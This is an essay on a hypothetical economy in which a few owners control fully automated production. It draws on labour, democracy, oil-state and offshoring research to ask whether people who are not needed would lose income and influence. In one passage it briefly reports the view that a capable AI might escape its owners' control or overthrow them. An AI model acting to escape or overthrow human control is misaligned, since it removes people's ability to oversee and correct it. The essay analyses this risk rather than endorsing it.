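# Control of fully automated production by a small group: economic concentration and its limits

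## The scenario and the argument for concern

Control of fully automated production by a small group is a hypothetical scenario in which a few people or organisations control machines that extract energy and materials, make goods and build more machines. The owners would therefore need neither workers nor outside suppliers. Economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have debated the consequences since at least 2023. Their common worry is that owners who don't need other people's work would have little reason to share what the machines make, and that everyone else would have little power to make them share it.

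The scenario has no close equivalent today. One owner has a large tract of land, where self-driving excavators dig ore and quarry stone. Solar panels and a reactor power a smelter, a chemical works and a chip plant, and robotic arms turn their output into motors, batteries, pipes and circuit boards. Some of those parts go into houses, vehicles and greenhouses for the owner's use, and the rest go into more excavators, solar panels and robotic arms. Machines do the repairs, and software does the engineering, scheduling and accounts. The owner decides what to make and has no wages or invoices to pay.

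In direct automated production, machines under one owner's command do all the extraction, manufacturing, maintenance and building of new machines, without hired workers or outside suppliers. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, describes a similar case, an economy with no human involvement in manufacturing or management. That economy could have many owners and many competing AI agents, and he assumes that its goal is to produce whatever people value most at market prices. Direct automated production only has to serve its owner's wishes.

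### How it differs from an automated firm of today

A modern factory can have almost no workers on the floor and still depend on many people elsewhere. A carmaker buys steel, chips and electricity, pays technicians and drivers, and needs customers to buy its cars. Even the largest companies are small compared with the world economy. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that it takes 1.5 million people to run Amazon, and that Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year against a world GDP of $110 trillion. That is 0.6 percent, which overstates Walmart's share of the economy because revenue includes the cost of what the company buys from others, and GDP does not count those purchases twice.

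In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho illustrates how owners could move from selling goods to producing what they want for themselves. In his example, a wealthy family owns a car factory. Today it sells the cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make household robots and use them to grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would then get what it wants without selling anything or hiring anyone. GDP, which mostly records market transactions, would no longer be a useful measure of what such a household produces. Carvalho says families might only partly supply themselves. They would then still have to pay suppliers for the rest.

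The two arrangements differ most in how the loss of customers affects owners. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that each save money by automating but take wages away from people who buy from all of them. No firm bears the full cost of the demand it destroys, so together they automate too much, which hurts workers and leaves every firm with lower profits than if all had held back. That result gives present-day owners a selfish reason to care whether other people have money, though competition keeps them from acting on it alone. An owner whose machines make the things she wants doesn't have this reason, because she has no sales to lose.

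*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes what automation can technically do from whether it can pay for its own expansion. Until the returns from automated production are enough to finance further building, its owners may still rely on workers' savings. The owner in the scenario above therefore no longer needs people as workers, suppliers, customers or lenders, but an owner could stop needing them in some of these roles years before the others.

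Production is still far from fully automated. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, the world's stock of industrial robots grew 9 percent to a record 5 million in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year. General-purpose machines are much rarer. The federation separately counted only about 7,000 humanoid robots sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, from the Romanian outlet DCNews. Buyers wanted many of those to generate training data, and carmakers testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten.

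### Capital, labour and full automation

Labour is human effort, mental or physical, that produces something of value. Capital is everything else that is productive, such as machines, buildings, computers and land. In a barber's shop, the chair and scissors are capital and the haircutting is labour. The difficulty arises because a robot that cuts hair is also capital, even though it does the barber's work.

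The capital share is the part of total income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. If a barbershop earns $100 after paying for shampoo and electricity, and $60 of that goes to the barbers, the capital share is 40 percent. If the owner buys robots to replace the barbers and keeps prices the same, the capital share becomes 100 percent. In whole economies, it has been fairly steady. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put it at 20 to 40 percent historically in the developed world, with a recent rise to as much as 44 percent in American business outside farming. About half of world GDP, or roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, according to 80,000 Hours, and automation could redirect that income to the owners of capital.

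Full automation is the state in which machines can do every task that production needs, at no higher cost than people. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world in which capital is abundant and it is technically feasible to automate every good and service, or a close substitute for it. They add that people in such a world might still work, even at very high wages. For example, some customers may always want a human singer. Trammell and Patel would still call this full automation because production could continue without human workers.

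Full automation could exist without direct automated production, because the first term describes a technology and the second describes who commands it. If every household owned an equal share of the robots, incomes would be fairly equal even if all income went to owners of capital.

### The argument

Versions of the argument for concern vary, but most of them rest on some form of these five premises:

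1. Machines can do all the work that production and its own reproduction need.
2. A small group can command the whole chain without suppliers holding it up or rivals overtaking it.
3. The output then goes to the owners.
4. People whom production does not need lose their means of claiming a share.
5. Existing institutions do not make up for that loss.

If all five hold, a few owners end up with nearly everything the economy makes, and everyone else has only what the owners choose to give them.

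Whether machines could do all the work is an engineering question. Full automation would require more than clever software, because machines would also have to make the machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that the hard part is controlling the machines. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, and he thinks a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines under competent control can already do skilled physical work. Starting from these premises, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. AGI does not exist, however, and he wrote in August 2026 that current systems are not close to it and that the economy has few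 autonomous robots.

Whether a group can control the whole production chain depends on business and strategy. A group could own superb robots and still have to bargain with the only firm that makes some essential part, or a competitor might copy its design. The claim that output goes to the owners seems almost trivial by comparison, because under ordinary property law whoever owns a machine and its materials owns what it makes, though a legislature could change that law.

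Most of the disagreement is over the last two premises. Workers today can strike or leave for another employer, and governments get much of their revenue from taxes on wages. Full automation would weaken both workers' bargaining power and this source of revenue. Whether it would also weaken votes, courts and the power to tax is a separate question. Someone could accept the argument up to that point and still expect a fully automated democracy to keep taxing its robot owners and paying its citizens.

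The premises can also hold to different degrees. An owner who needs a thousand people still depends on people, but much less than one who needs a million. The conclusion also depends on some premises more than others. Carvalho holds that owners could stop needing workers however many AI companies there are, because even if thousands of competing owners all had robots, people with only their labour to sell would have nothing the owners needed. On his account, a weaker version of the argument holds without a single dominant group. It concerns a class of owners, and leaves open how large that class is and how easily others could join it.

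### Who has made it, and what they fear

An early statement of the argument is the essay *The benevolence of the butcher*, which appeared on an online forum in 2023. Its title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The essay argues that machinery has so far multiplied what workers can do but produced nothing without them, so owners have had to keep workers alive, schooled and more or less content. The author then imagines 10,000 people with exclusive control of AGI and human-equivalent robots, who trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would be useless because the owners would not need anyone else's labour.

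A reply beneath the essay raised an objection that people have made to the argument ever since. States collect taxes by the threat of force, and citizens of a democracy keep their votes whether or not anyone wants their work, so it is unclear why they would depend on the butcher's kindness. The author answered that these institutions themselves rest on mutual need and might outlive it only for a while, out of inertia. The same reply also argued that if everyone else were left to fend for themselves, they could build their own machines later, unless the 10,000 also held the natural resources. Being unneeded does not by itself stop people from growing food and working for one another. They would become destitute only if they also lost access to land and materials, or to the money to buy them.

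Several fuller versions of the argument came out in 2025. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* compares a state that lives on AI revenue to one that lives on oil and can neglect its people. They expect companies to stop hiring and governments to cut public spending, until most people cannot support themselves and lack the bargaining power to object. Part of their series began as a separate essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Some readers took that essay to be about inequality between rich and poor, so its author later added a note clarifying that the main point was that AI able to replace labour would weaken society's incentives to care about humans. Carvalho goes further and considers an elite that sees no reason for the masses to exist, though he presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but worth examining because it would be so bad.

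Trammell and Patel, writing in December 2025, consider a milder outcome, relative inequality. They argue that without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when full automation arrived and who then saved the most, or to their heirs. Others could live comfortably but own a vanishing fraction of the world. Trammell and Patel also think democracy could survive the change with some care, so they disagree with Drago and Laine on the fourth premise and perhaps the fifth.

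80,000 Hours sees the harm as political. Nearly everyone could be materially better off than the very rich are now, if the powerful allowed it, and still have no say in decisions that shape their lives. The article also covers routes to that outcome that do not depend on owning factories, such as a coup by automated armed forces. Binder shares the political worry but focuses mainly on governments. Citizens who supply neither taxes nor soldiers would lose their leverage over the state, even though the same machines could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation.

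Some of these fears rest on more assumptions than others. Extreme relative inequality follows fairly directly if machines do the work, a few people own them and nobody redistributes the proceeds. Mass poverty also requires that people lose the ability to provide for themselves and that no government or donor steps in. People could lose their political voice even if everyone had enough to eat. A guaranteed income would address poverty but do little about the other two fears, since whoever funds it might also be able to withdraw it.

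### Two neighbouring scenarios

In this scenario, advanced AI does what its owners tell it to do, and the danger comes from that obedience. Carvalho describes it as "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI". Much of the public discussion of advanced AI instead concerns systems that escape human control and pursue their own ends. 80,000 Hours expects that many possible futures would contain some of both. A commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* predicted that a sufficiently capable AI would soon overthrow its nominal owner. The essay's author replied that the argument assumes AI of roughly human ability, capable enough to be a controllable worker but no more. For machines far beyond human ability, obedience is therefore a further assumption.

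The scenario also differs from ordinary market concentration. Trammell and Patel note that two firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which adds very little to inequality because carrots bring in so little of national income. Concentration among AI companies is more serious. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power has become concentrated in a few such firms, almost by accident. But a firm like his has power because customers need its product. Carvalho describes how it might use that power: once a client has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its operations around a supplier's AI, the supplier can raise the price and take most of the gain. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Competition would ease it, because clients would switch if anyone could run a capable model cheaply. An owner who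 produces directly has no clients to overcharge, and cheap AI for everyone would not make that owner need other people's work again, though it might let some of those people become owners themselves.

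## Why being needed gives people income and influence

According to the argument's fourth premise, people who are not needed for production lose their means of claiming a share of its output. There are obvious exceptions, such as the pensions that most rich countries pay to ninety-year-olds, whose work no employer needs. But the people who fund those pensions do work, and they expect to be old one day, so we can infer little from them about a world in which production requires nobody's work.

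### Dependence and leverage

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave a general account of why being needed gives a person power. On his definition, one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants something that the other can provide, and falls with how easily it can get that thing elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. Emerson then equates each party's power with the other's dependence:

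Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

Here Pab is A's power over B, and Dba is B's dependence on A. Leverage is this power as it appears in bargaining. If A needs B less than B needs A, A has a power advantage equal to Pab minus Pba. Emerson left open how to combine wants and alternatives into a single number, so his equations give the direction of a shift in power but not its size.

Suppose a bakery employs twenty bakers, each of whom brings in $50 a day more than her wage. If one quits, the owner can hire a slower replacement who brings in $40 more than the same wage, so losing one baker costs the owner only $10 a day. If all twenty walk out and nobody will replace them, the owner loses $1,000 a day, so the bakers can ask for more as a group. But if the owner can rent machines that do the same work equally well for the same money, a walkout costs the owner nothing, even though the bakers need their wages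 as much as before.

Emerson argued that power is a property of a relationship, not of a person. Someone can dominate one neighbour and take orders from another. So an owner who needs no workers might still need a government's permission to mine, and people with no leverage over the owner might still have some over the government.

Emerson also listed four changes that can restore balance to an unequal relationship. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger one offers, or find it somewhere else. It can give the stronger party a bigger stake in the relationship, usually by offering status. Or weaker parties can combine so that the stronger one has nobody else to turn to, which is how Emerson saw organised labour. Full automation would weaken unions most, because a union works by enrolling the people who might otherwise replace its members, and it can't enrol machines. People could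 still live more simply, or grow their own food if they had land. Owners with every material comfort might still want admiration. Emerson noted that prestige is easy to give and that many people value it highly, but an owner would probably be as satisfied with a few thousand admirers as with a few billion.

### Exploiters and oppressors

Losing leverage could leave people poor or put them in danger. In *A Neo-Marxist class analysis*, Wright (2004) explains the difference by distinguishing two ways a group can benefit at others' expense by keeping them away from productive resources such as land. In exploitation, the group also takes what the excluded people produce, so it needs them to stay alive and keep working. In what Wright calls nonexploitative economic oppression, the group takes the resources but has no use for the excluded people's labour.

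Wright's example is European settlement. Settlers in both southern Africa and North America took land from indigenous peoples. White South Africans then relied on indigenous workers, first as tenant farmers and farm labourers and later as miners. Settlers in North America did not rely on indigenous labour, and Wright argues that this made genocide a possible response to resistance. Nineteenth-century Americans had a saying that the only good Indian was a dead one. Wright observes that nobody says this about workers, because employers need their labour.

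Even so, being needed gave people very limited protection. According to Wright, it restrained what white South Africans could do to the people they had dispossessed, but it did not give those people their land back.

Wright says only that this kind of oppressor does not need the people it excludes. It might also gain from their disappearance if they occupy or contest something it wants. An owner of automated production who wanted most of the world's land and minerals would have a reason to want other people gone. An owner whose machines could meet every wish from a small part of a country might be indifferent to other people, and could be generous with little sacrifice.

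Wright expects exploiters' ideologies to make some room for the interests of the people they exploit, because exploiters need those people's cooperation. He thinks oppressors who don't need cooperation use ideology mainly to quiet their own consciences. If he is right, owners who stopped needing workers would also have less reason to justify themselves to the public.

### Wages and strikes

Workers have leverage over an employer even if they never strike. Wright points out that they always keep some control over how hard they work, because they are "conscious agents, not robots". Employers must therefore pay for supervision or win workers' goodwill, for example by offering a career inside the firm. Scarce workers can ask for more. Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, mention Silicon Valley firms that compete for programmers with stock options, free meals and laundry. Full automation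 would replace workers with machines that don't hold back effort.

Strikes can win more than higher wages. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that coal helped workers win mass democracy because they could cut off the supply. Large deposits of good coal lay in a few places, such as South Wales, the Ruhr and Appalachia. By the end of the nineteenth century, a small number of railways, canals and ports carried coal from these places to every factory and town that ran on steam. The miners, railwaymen and dockers who dug and moved it were a fairly small part of the workforce, but they could stop much of the economy.

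Coal miners often used this position. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck at about three times the average rate for major industries, and their strikes lasted longer. Mitchell attributes some of their militancy to the layout of the mines, where men worked in pairs out of a supervisor's sight and decided for themselves where to cut. In Germany, waves of coal strikes in 1889 pushed Kaiser Wilhelm II into dropping Bismarck's hard line and backing labour reforms. The Kaiser called an international conference on labour standards. On the day it opened in March 1890, miners in England and Wales began a strike that grew to 260,000 people.

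People had demanded better lives long before this, but Mitchell writes in his later book that they had lacked "an effective way of forcing the powerful to listen" (passage reproduced in the blog post *Democracy and fossil fuels*).

Oil gave workers less leverage than coal. According to Columbia News, Columbia University's news service, Mitchell argues that the oil industry needs comparatively few workers, none of whom have to go underground. Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017), another account of his book, connects this to Winston Churchill's decision to move the Royal Navy from coal to oil. The navy's coal came from South Wales, where miners were striking when Churchill took charge of the fleet, and he wrote that the threat of a general strike "must be dealt with". He had other reasons to want oil, which was a better fuel for warships, but the episode shows a government considering workers'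 ability to interrupt supply when it chose a fuel.

By Emerson's definition, workers' leverage depends less on how many of them do a job than on whether anyone can do without them. A few irreplaceable technicians might have more leverage than a million farmhands, and the last human workers in a nearly automated economy might briefly be in that position. Mitchell's history is also a reason not to expect too much from the loss of any one source of leverage. Rich countries also came to depend on oil, and many stayed democratic and kept their welfare states. But they still needed their people for almost everything else, which would no longer be true under full automation.

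### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Governments also need people, because a state funded by taxes on wages collects more when its citizens are healthy and skilled. Spending on schools and roads therefore partly pays for itself. Drago and Laine expect full automation to break this link because revenue would come from companies instead. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

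A government that taxed ten robot companies instead of ten million workers might collect just as much, but it would depend on those ten companies. In Emerson's terms, the companies would gain the leverage that the workers lost. They could threaten to move, or offer to pay more in return for favourable laws.

War also gave ordinary people influence, because rulers needed them as soldiers and taxpayers. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why modern democracies arose and identifies military needs as an important cause. Rulers wanted large armies and found it easier to recruit men who had political rights. They also needed money for war, and citizens who paid higher taxes asked for the vote in exchange. Most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. This timing fits von Knebel's account, but a major war can also discredit or topple an old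 regime, which could itself lead to a wider vote.

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, uses a much older example from MacInnes and colleagues to show that a new technology can change which kinds of society are able to compete. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and their chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry then replaced the charioteers, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. By the same reasoning, automated armies might reverse the shift to massed infantry, because a ruler could fight without many soldiers.

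Rulers also depend on people to carry out their orders. An official can delay a file or leak it, and a police officer can decline to shoot. Such refusals matter partly because authority extends only as far as other people's willingness to support it. Emerson gives the example of a university dean who can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the demand. If the dean told the same lecturer to polish his car, the faculty would side with the lecturer.

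The same holds for a president who orders officials to ignore an election result. The order has to pass through many people, each of whom can check whether the job allows it and guess whether colleagues would comply. Software that carried out every command from its owner would remove this restraint. But designers could also build systems that refuse illegal orders or require several people to approve serious ones. Automating an office therefore doesn't have to remove the restraint, as long as someone other than the ruler decides how the software works.

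### Why elites extended the vote

A citizen's vote counts the same whether or not anyone wants her work. But people may have got the vote because elites needed something from them or feared them. If so, they could lose it once elites neither needed nor feared them.

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich rulers in the nineteenth century gave poor people the vote to prevent revolution, even though the poor would use it to tax the rich. A promise of higher spending would not have been enough, because the poor could threaten revolt only at certain moments, and the rich could stop paying once such a moment had passed. Giving the poor the vote made the promise believable, because the poor could then set the taxes themselves.

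A small example with invented numbers shows how their model works. Out of 100 people, 80 are poor and earn 50 a year each, and 20 are rich and earn 300 each, so total income is 10,000. In a revolution the poor seize everything, but the upheaval destroys half of it, which leaves each of them 62.5 a year. In a democracy, the poor majority sets a tax of 50 percent and divides the proceeds equally among everyone. Each poor person then has 75 and each rich person 200. (A higher tax would raise nothing in this example, because people would move their capital into household production that the state can't tax.)

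The rich would rather pay that tax only in years when a revolt is possible. A poor person would then have 75 in dangerous years and 50 in quiet ones. If one year in five is dangerous, this averages 55, which is worse than the 62.5 from a revolution, so the poor should revolt while they can unless the rich give them the vote. If four years in five are dangerous, the average is 70, and temporary payments are enough to prevent a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude, oddly, that a well-organised poor population may be less likely to get the vote. They suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state.

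Acemoglu and Robinson support the theory with the history of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes there rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person gets everything, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 in 1901. These dates are consistent with votes leading to redistribution, but the share of skilled workers was also growing, which Acemoglu and Robinson count as a main cause of the fall in inequality, and the tax figures span the First World War.

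Elites might also have extended the vote because their values changed, because competing factions wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson think that all three contributed, especially to votes for women, but that fear of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to poorer people.

Von Knebel doubts this and thinks rulers cared more about armies, taxes and an educated workforce. His main evidence that fear of revolt mattered less is that countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. That seems a weak test, because nineteenth-century governments also feared crowds and general strikes, which don't require many guns. He also sets aside revolutions and focuses on transitions that leaders started or helped along, so his review could easily understate how much fear of revolt mattered.

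Which explanation is right may not matter much for the future of democracy, because full automation would remove the need for workers and taxpayers, and perhaps for soldiers. It might also make revolts easier to put down. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, credit Garfinkel (2021) with the inference that because industrialisation spread economic power among workers who could organise, those workers will lose their political power if AI takes away their economic power. In the numerical example, the poor have a reason to revolt only if at least 40 percent of the economy survives the attempt and they end up controlling it. If automated forces could defeat any uprising, the rich would have no reason to offer the poor anything.

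But the model explains why people without the vote receive it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back afterwards, on the grounds that excluding people becomes difficult once they can vote and have formed parties. Garfinkel's inference therefore also requires an elite to be willing and able to remove rights that people already have. Voters in a democracy could use those rights to tax automated production before owners became strong enough to resist.

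Being needed is not enough to protect democracy, however. Von Knebel reports that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and that only about a fifth of democracies that start becoming more autocratic avoid a breakdown. All of those countries still needed workers. It's harder to say whether democracy could survive if workers were no longer needed. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to raise social tensions in advanced democracies but thinks economic growth and capable governments may limit the damage. His forecast is mainly about a growing gap between groups of workers, a milder change than full automation.

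### The comparison with oil states

No country has automated everything, but rentier states already get most of their revenue without needing much work from their citizens, because they rely mainly on a resource such as oil instead of taxes on people's work. Drago and Laine base their comparison with AI on the claim that such states have little reason to educate their people or keep them healthy. They call the AI version the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

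Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weak. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals still in the ground bring a government no income, and the World Bank, which they quote, blames the poverty on a long history of conflict and authoritarian rule.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, after accounting for income and other differences. The association held outside the Middle East, and he found a similar pattern for other minerals but not for farm exports. Ross found some evidence for three explanations: governments with oil money could keep taxes low and buy support, they could spend more on their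 security forces, and growth from oil did not bring the social changes that tend to accompany democracy.

Ross's comparison has a well-known weakness. Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, and those differences might explain both their governments and their reliance on oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), therefore used much longer historical records to follow each country over time. If oil causes autocracy, a country should become less democratic, or fail to become more so, as it relies more on oil. They generally found no such link, and in many of their tests greater reliance on resources was associated with more democracy.

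Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited by Drago and Laine, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, which has a large oil fund, had been a stable democracy with an effective civil service for decades before it found oil. If the same pattern holds for automation, countries with strong democracies have much better prospects than the examples of Congo and Saudi Arabia suggest. They would do well to protect their democratic institutions before production no longer requires people, because building them afterwards could be far harder.

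Autocracies with oil differ greatly from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country had the same ruler from the 1970s throughout the period they compare. Both were very poor at the start, and each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014.

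| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Fall | 94 percent | 59 percent |
| Regional average for comparison | 32 | 89 |

Eibl and Hertog label Oman's figures child mortality and Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality, so the levels may not be strictly comparable, but a difference in measures would not explain so large a gap. Oman's death rate ended far below the Middle Eastern average, while Equatorial Guinea's stayed above the already high average for sub-Saharan Africa. Under Sultan Qaboos, Oman quickly expanded its public services. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small circle kept the oil wealth, and the state did little beyond maintaining its security forces.

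The comparison is imperfect because the resource figures begin in 1995 and the mortality figures in 1971, so Oman may have had money to spend for longer. Still, similar resource income does not force rulers to behave alike. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers with oil money to enrich themselves and a few allies unless they see a threat to their rule. They find that credible threats of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies, and Oman especially, to build welfare states. Oman's people got clinics and schools even though the state did not depend on their taxes, apparently because their ruler feared they might revolt.

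Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring. A ruler who pays for welfare out of fear still has no economic reason to do so, and can return to repression once the danger passes. They also expect AI to help governments spot threats early and defeat armed uprisings. The first objection is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's point about promises, and Oman at least partly answers it, since the improvement there lasted four decades without democracy. The second objection is more serious, because AI surveillance and force would remove the ruler's fear.

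### Where the comparison fails

Oil rulers depend on far more people than the owner of fully automated production would. They need foreign buyers for their oil, engineers to extract it and soldiers to guard it. These needs limit what a ruler can do, but they don't necessarily help ordinary citizens, because leverage goes to the people the ruler needs. A ruler who sells to foreign companies and hires foreign engineers has to keep them happy, but can still neglect a village next to the oilfield.

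Comparisons with oil states may make full automation look safer than it would be. Rulers of oil states still need buyers and engineers, but an owner whose machines did all the work would need neither. Drago and Laine add that oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. Owners of machines that build more machines would have no such reason.

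Other differences point the opposite way. In many oil states the government controls the resource, so the same people collect the money and command the police. Private owners of automated production would have to deal with a government they did not automatically control, which in a democracy would answer to voters. Oil also makes a country rich without making it better at producing other things, whereas a fully automated economy could produce almost anything. Providing everyone with food and medicine might take only a small part of its output, so a mildly generous owner or a moderately effective government could do a great deal of good.

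Mitchell also objects that most research on rentier states starts once oil has become government revenue and ignores how people extract, ship and use it. He says this research treats the problem as one that affects only producer countries, even though rich democracies depend on the same oil. His criticism also applies to the comparison with AI. Two governments could get the same share of their revenue from automated production, but citizens could have much more leverage in the country where people still ran the ports and power stations.

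### The power to disrupt

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that democracy does not depend on people being needed as workers. Real power can come from being necessary for production or from being able to cause destruction, and many people might still be able to cause destruction after production stopped needing them. Trammell and Patel think it hopeless to preserve democracy by steering technology so that production always needs human labour. They suggest that a society could instead make sure its members kept enough power to demand a say in how it writes laws and divides resources, but not enough to destroy it. They compare this to going to the gym, which people had to do to stay fit once their work was no longer physical.

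The history above gives some support to the view that people can gain power from the damage they could do. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor win the vote because they can overthrow the government and destroy wealth, and their usefulness as workers plays no direct part. Oman's rulers seem to have built clinics out of a similar fear of revolt. Even a strike works partly through the damage it does. Emerson's definition is also broad enough to cover this kind of power, because an owner who wants to keep machines running depends on other people not to interfere with them.

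But the two kinds of power give owners different reasons to act. An employer who needs workers has a reason to keep them nearby and in reasonable health. An owner who only fears people would be safer without them. He might buy them off, as Oman's rulers did, but he could also watch them, disarm them or move them far from anything valuable. People who are feared but not needed would be in the position of Wright's oppressed group, whose resistance the stronger side can answer with force because it does not need their labour.

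Threats are also harder to use in bargaining than work is. Workers can strike for a day, go back and strike again, and everyone can see that they are offering work in return for higher pay. Someone who threatens serious damage has to persuade the other side that he would do it even though it might ruin him too, and that he won't repeat the threat after getting what he asked for. The people most willing to make such threats may represent only themselves, and their victims may include bystanders with as little power as they have. A union solves part of this problem by letting many workers speak through elected representatives and by punishing members who break an agreement. People who can only threaten harm would need a similar organisation, which an owner or government could easily treat as a criminal conspiracy.

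Trammell and Patel recognise the legal difficulty and call it political rather than technological. That is fair, but the political problem is large. The power to disrupt would have to be widespread and strong enough for owners to respect, yet too weak for any small group to cause a catastrophe. It would also have to stay within those limits as weapons and defences improved. Peaceful disruption, such as mass protest or a refusal to obey, would be far less dangerous, but it works best when someone still needs the protesters' cooperation.

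## How automated production differs from offshoring

Employers in rich countries have already replaced many of their domestic workers through offshoring, which means moving production to workers and suppliers in another country. A company can open its own factory there or pay a foreign manufacturer to make its goods.

Offshoring looks much like automation to a worker who loses her job to either. A woman who sews shirts in North Carolina loses the same wage whether her employer buys the shirts from Vietnam or installs machines to sew them. Both options also weaken the bargaining position of the workers who stay, because a manager who could move or automate the plant may be able to hold down wages without doing either.

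Offshoring moves an employer's dependence to other workers, suppliers and governments. A company that has its shirts made in Vietnam, for example, still needs Vietnamese workers, who earn wages, learn the trade and sometimes strike. Fully automated production would end the employer's dependence on workers and suppliers, but perhaps not on governments, since the machines have to be located in some country.

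Automation so far has resembled offshoring more than fully automated production, because even a factory with few workers depends on suppliers and technicians elsewhere.

### Five questions

| Question | Offshoring | Direct automated production |
|---|---|---|
| Who earns the money? | The company's owners, foreign workers and foreign suppliers | The owners of the machines |
| Who can halt production? | Foreign workers, suppliers, shippers and the host government | Governments, or anyone able to seize or damage the machines |
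| Who learns the techniques? | Workers, engineers and suppliers in the host country | The owner, unless others copy the machines |
| Which state can tax or regulate? | The host state, and the home state through the parent company and its imports | The state where the machines stand, and perhaps the owner's home state, with no payroll to tax |
| What happens to poorer countries? | Some gain jobs, skills and export income | They lose the market for their labour, but may own land or minerals that the machines need |

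Offshoring moves some wages abroad while automation eliminates them, but one country's accounts can hide this difference. Suppose a firm adds $100 of value to its materials and pays $60 of that in wages, including $25 to assembly workers. It then pays a foreign supplier $20 to do the assembly, and $15 of that goes to the supplier's workers. The firm now adds $80 of value at home and pays $35 in wages, so the labour share at home falls from 60 to 44 percent. Worldwide, workers still get $50 of the $100. If the firm's own machines did the assembly instead, workers would get $35, and if machines did everything, workers would get nothing.

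*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. In a simple model, immigrants whose skills differ from those of existing workers raise the total wages of existing workers, although people in the jobs that immigrants do best may lose. Robots could have the same effect. But the paper also shows that wages can fall once robots are productive enough that owners invest in them instead of in the equipment that human workers use. The comparison is also limited because a robot's earnings go to its owner, while an immigrant keeps and spends her wages.

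### What trade with China did to American workers

Much of the evidence on what happens when production moves to foreign workers comes from the growth of Chinese exports after 1990. Some of those exports came from Chinese competitors rather than American firms that had moved abroad, but the effect on American factory workers was similar.

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where people tend to both live and work. A zone that made toys or luggage faced far more Chinese competition than one that made things China hardly exported. Imports could also have risen because American demand grew, so the economists used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the increase due to China's growing capacity. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing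 jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Other local employers did not make up the loss. Roughly a tenth of those who lost employment later received federal disability insurance.

Autor and colleagues cautiously estimate that Chinese competition caused 21 percent of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007, or about 1.5 million jobs. A simpler calculation gave them 44 percent. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* puts the loss at 1.5 million to 2 million jobs in 2000–2007 alone. The national totals are less certain than the local effects, because comparing more and less exposed places cannot by itself show whether trade reduced employment across the country or partly moved it between regions.

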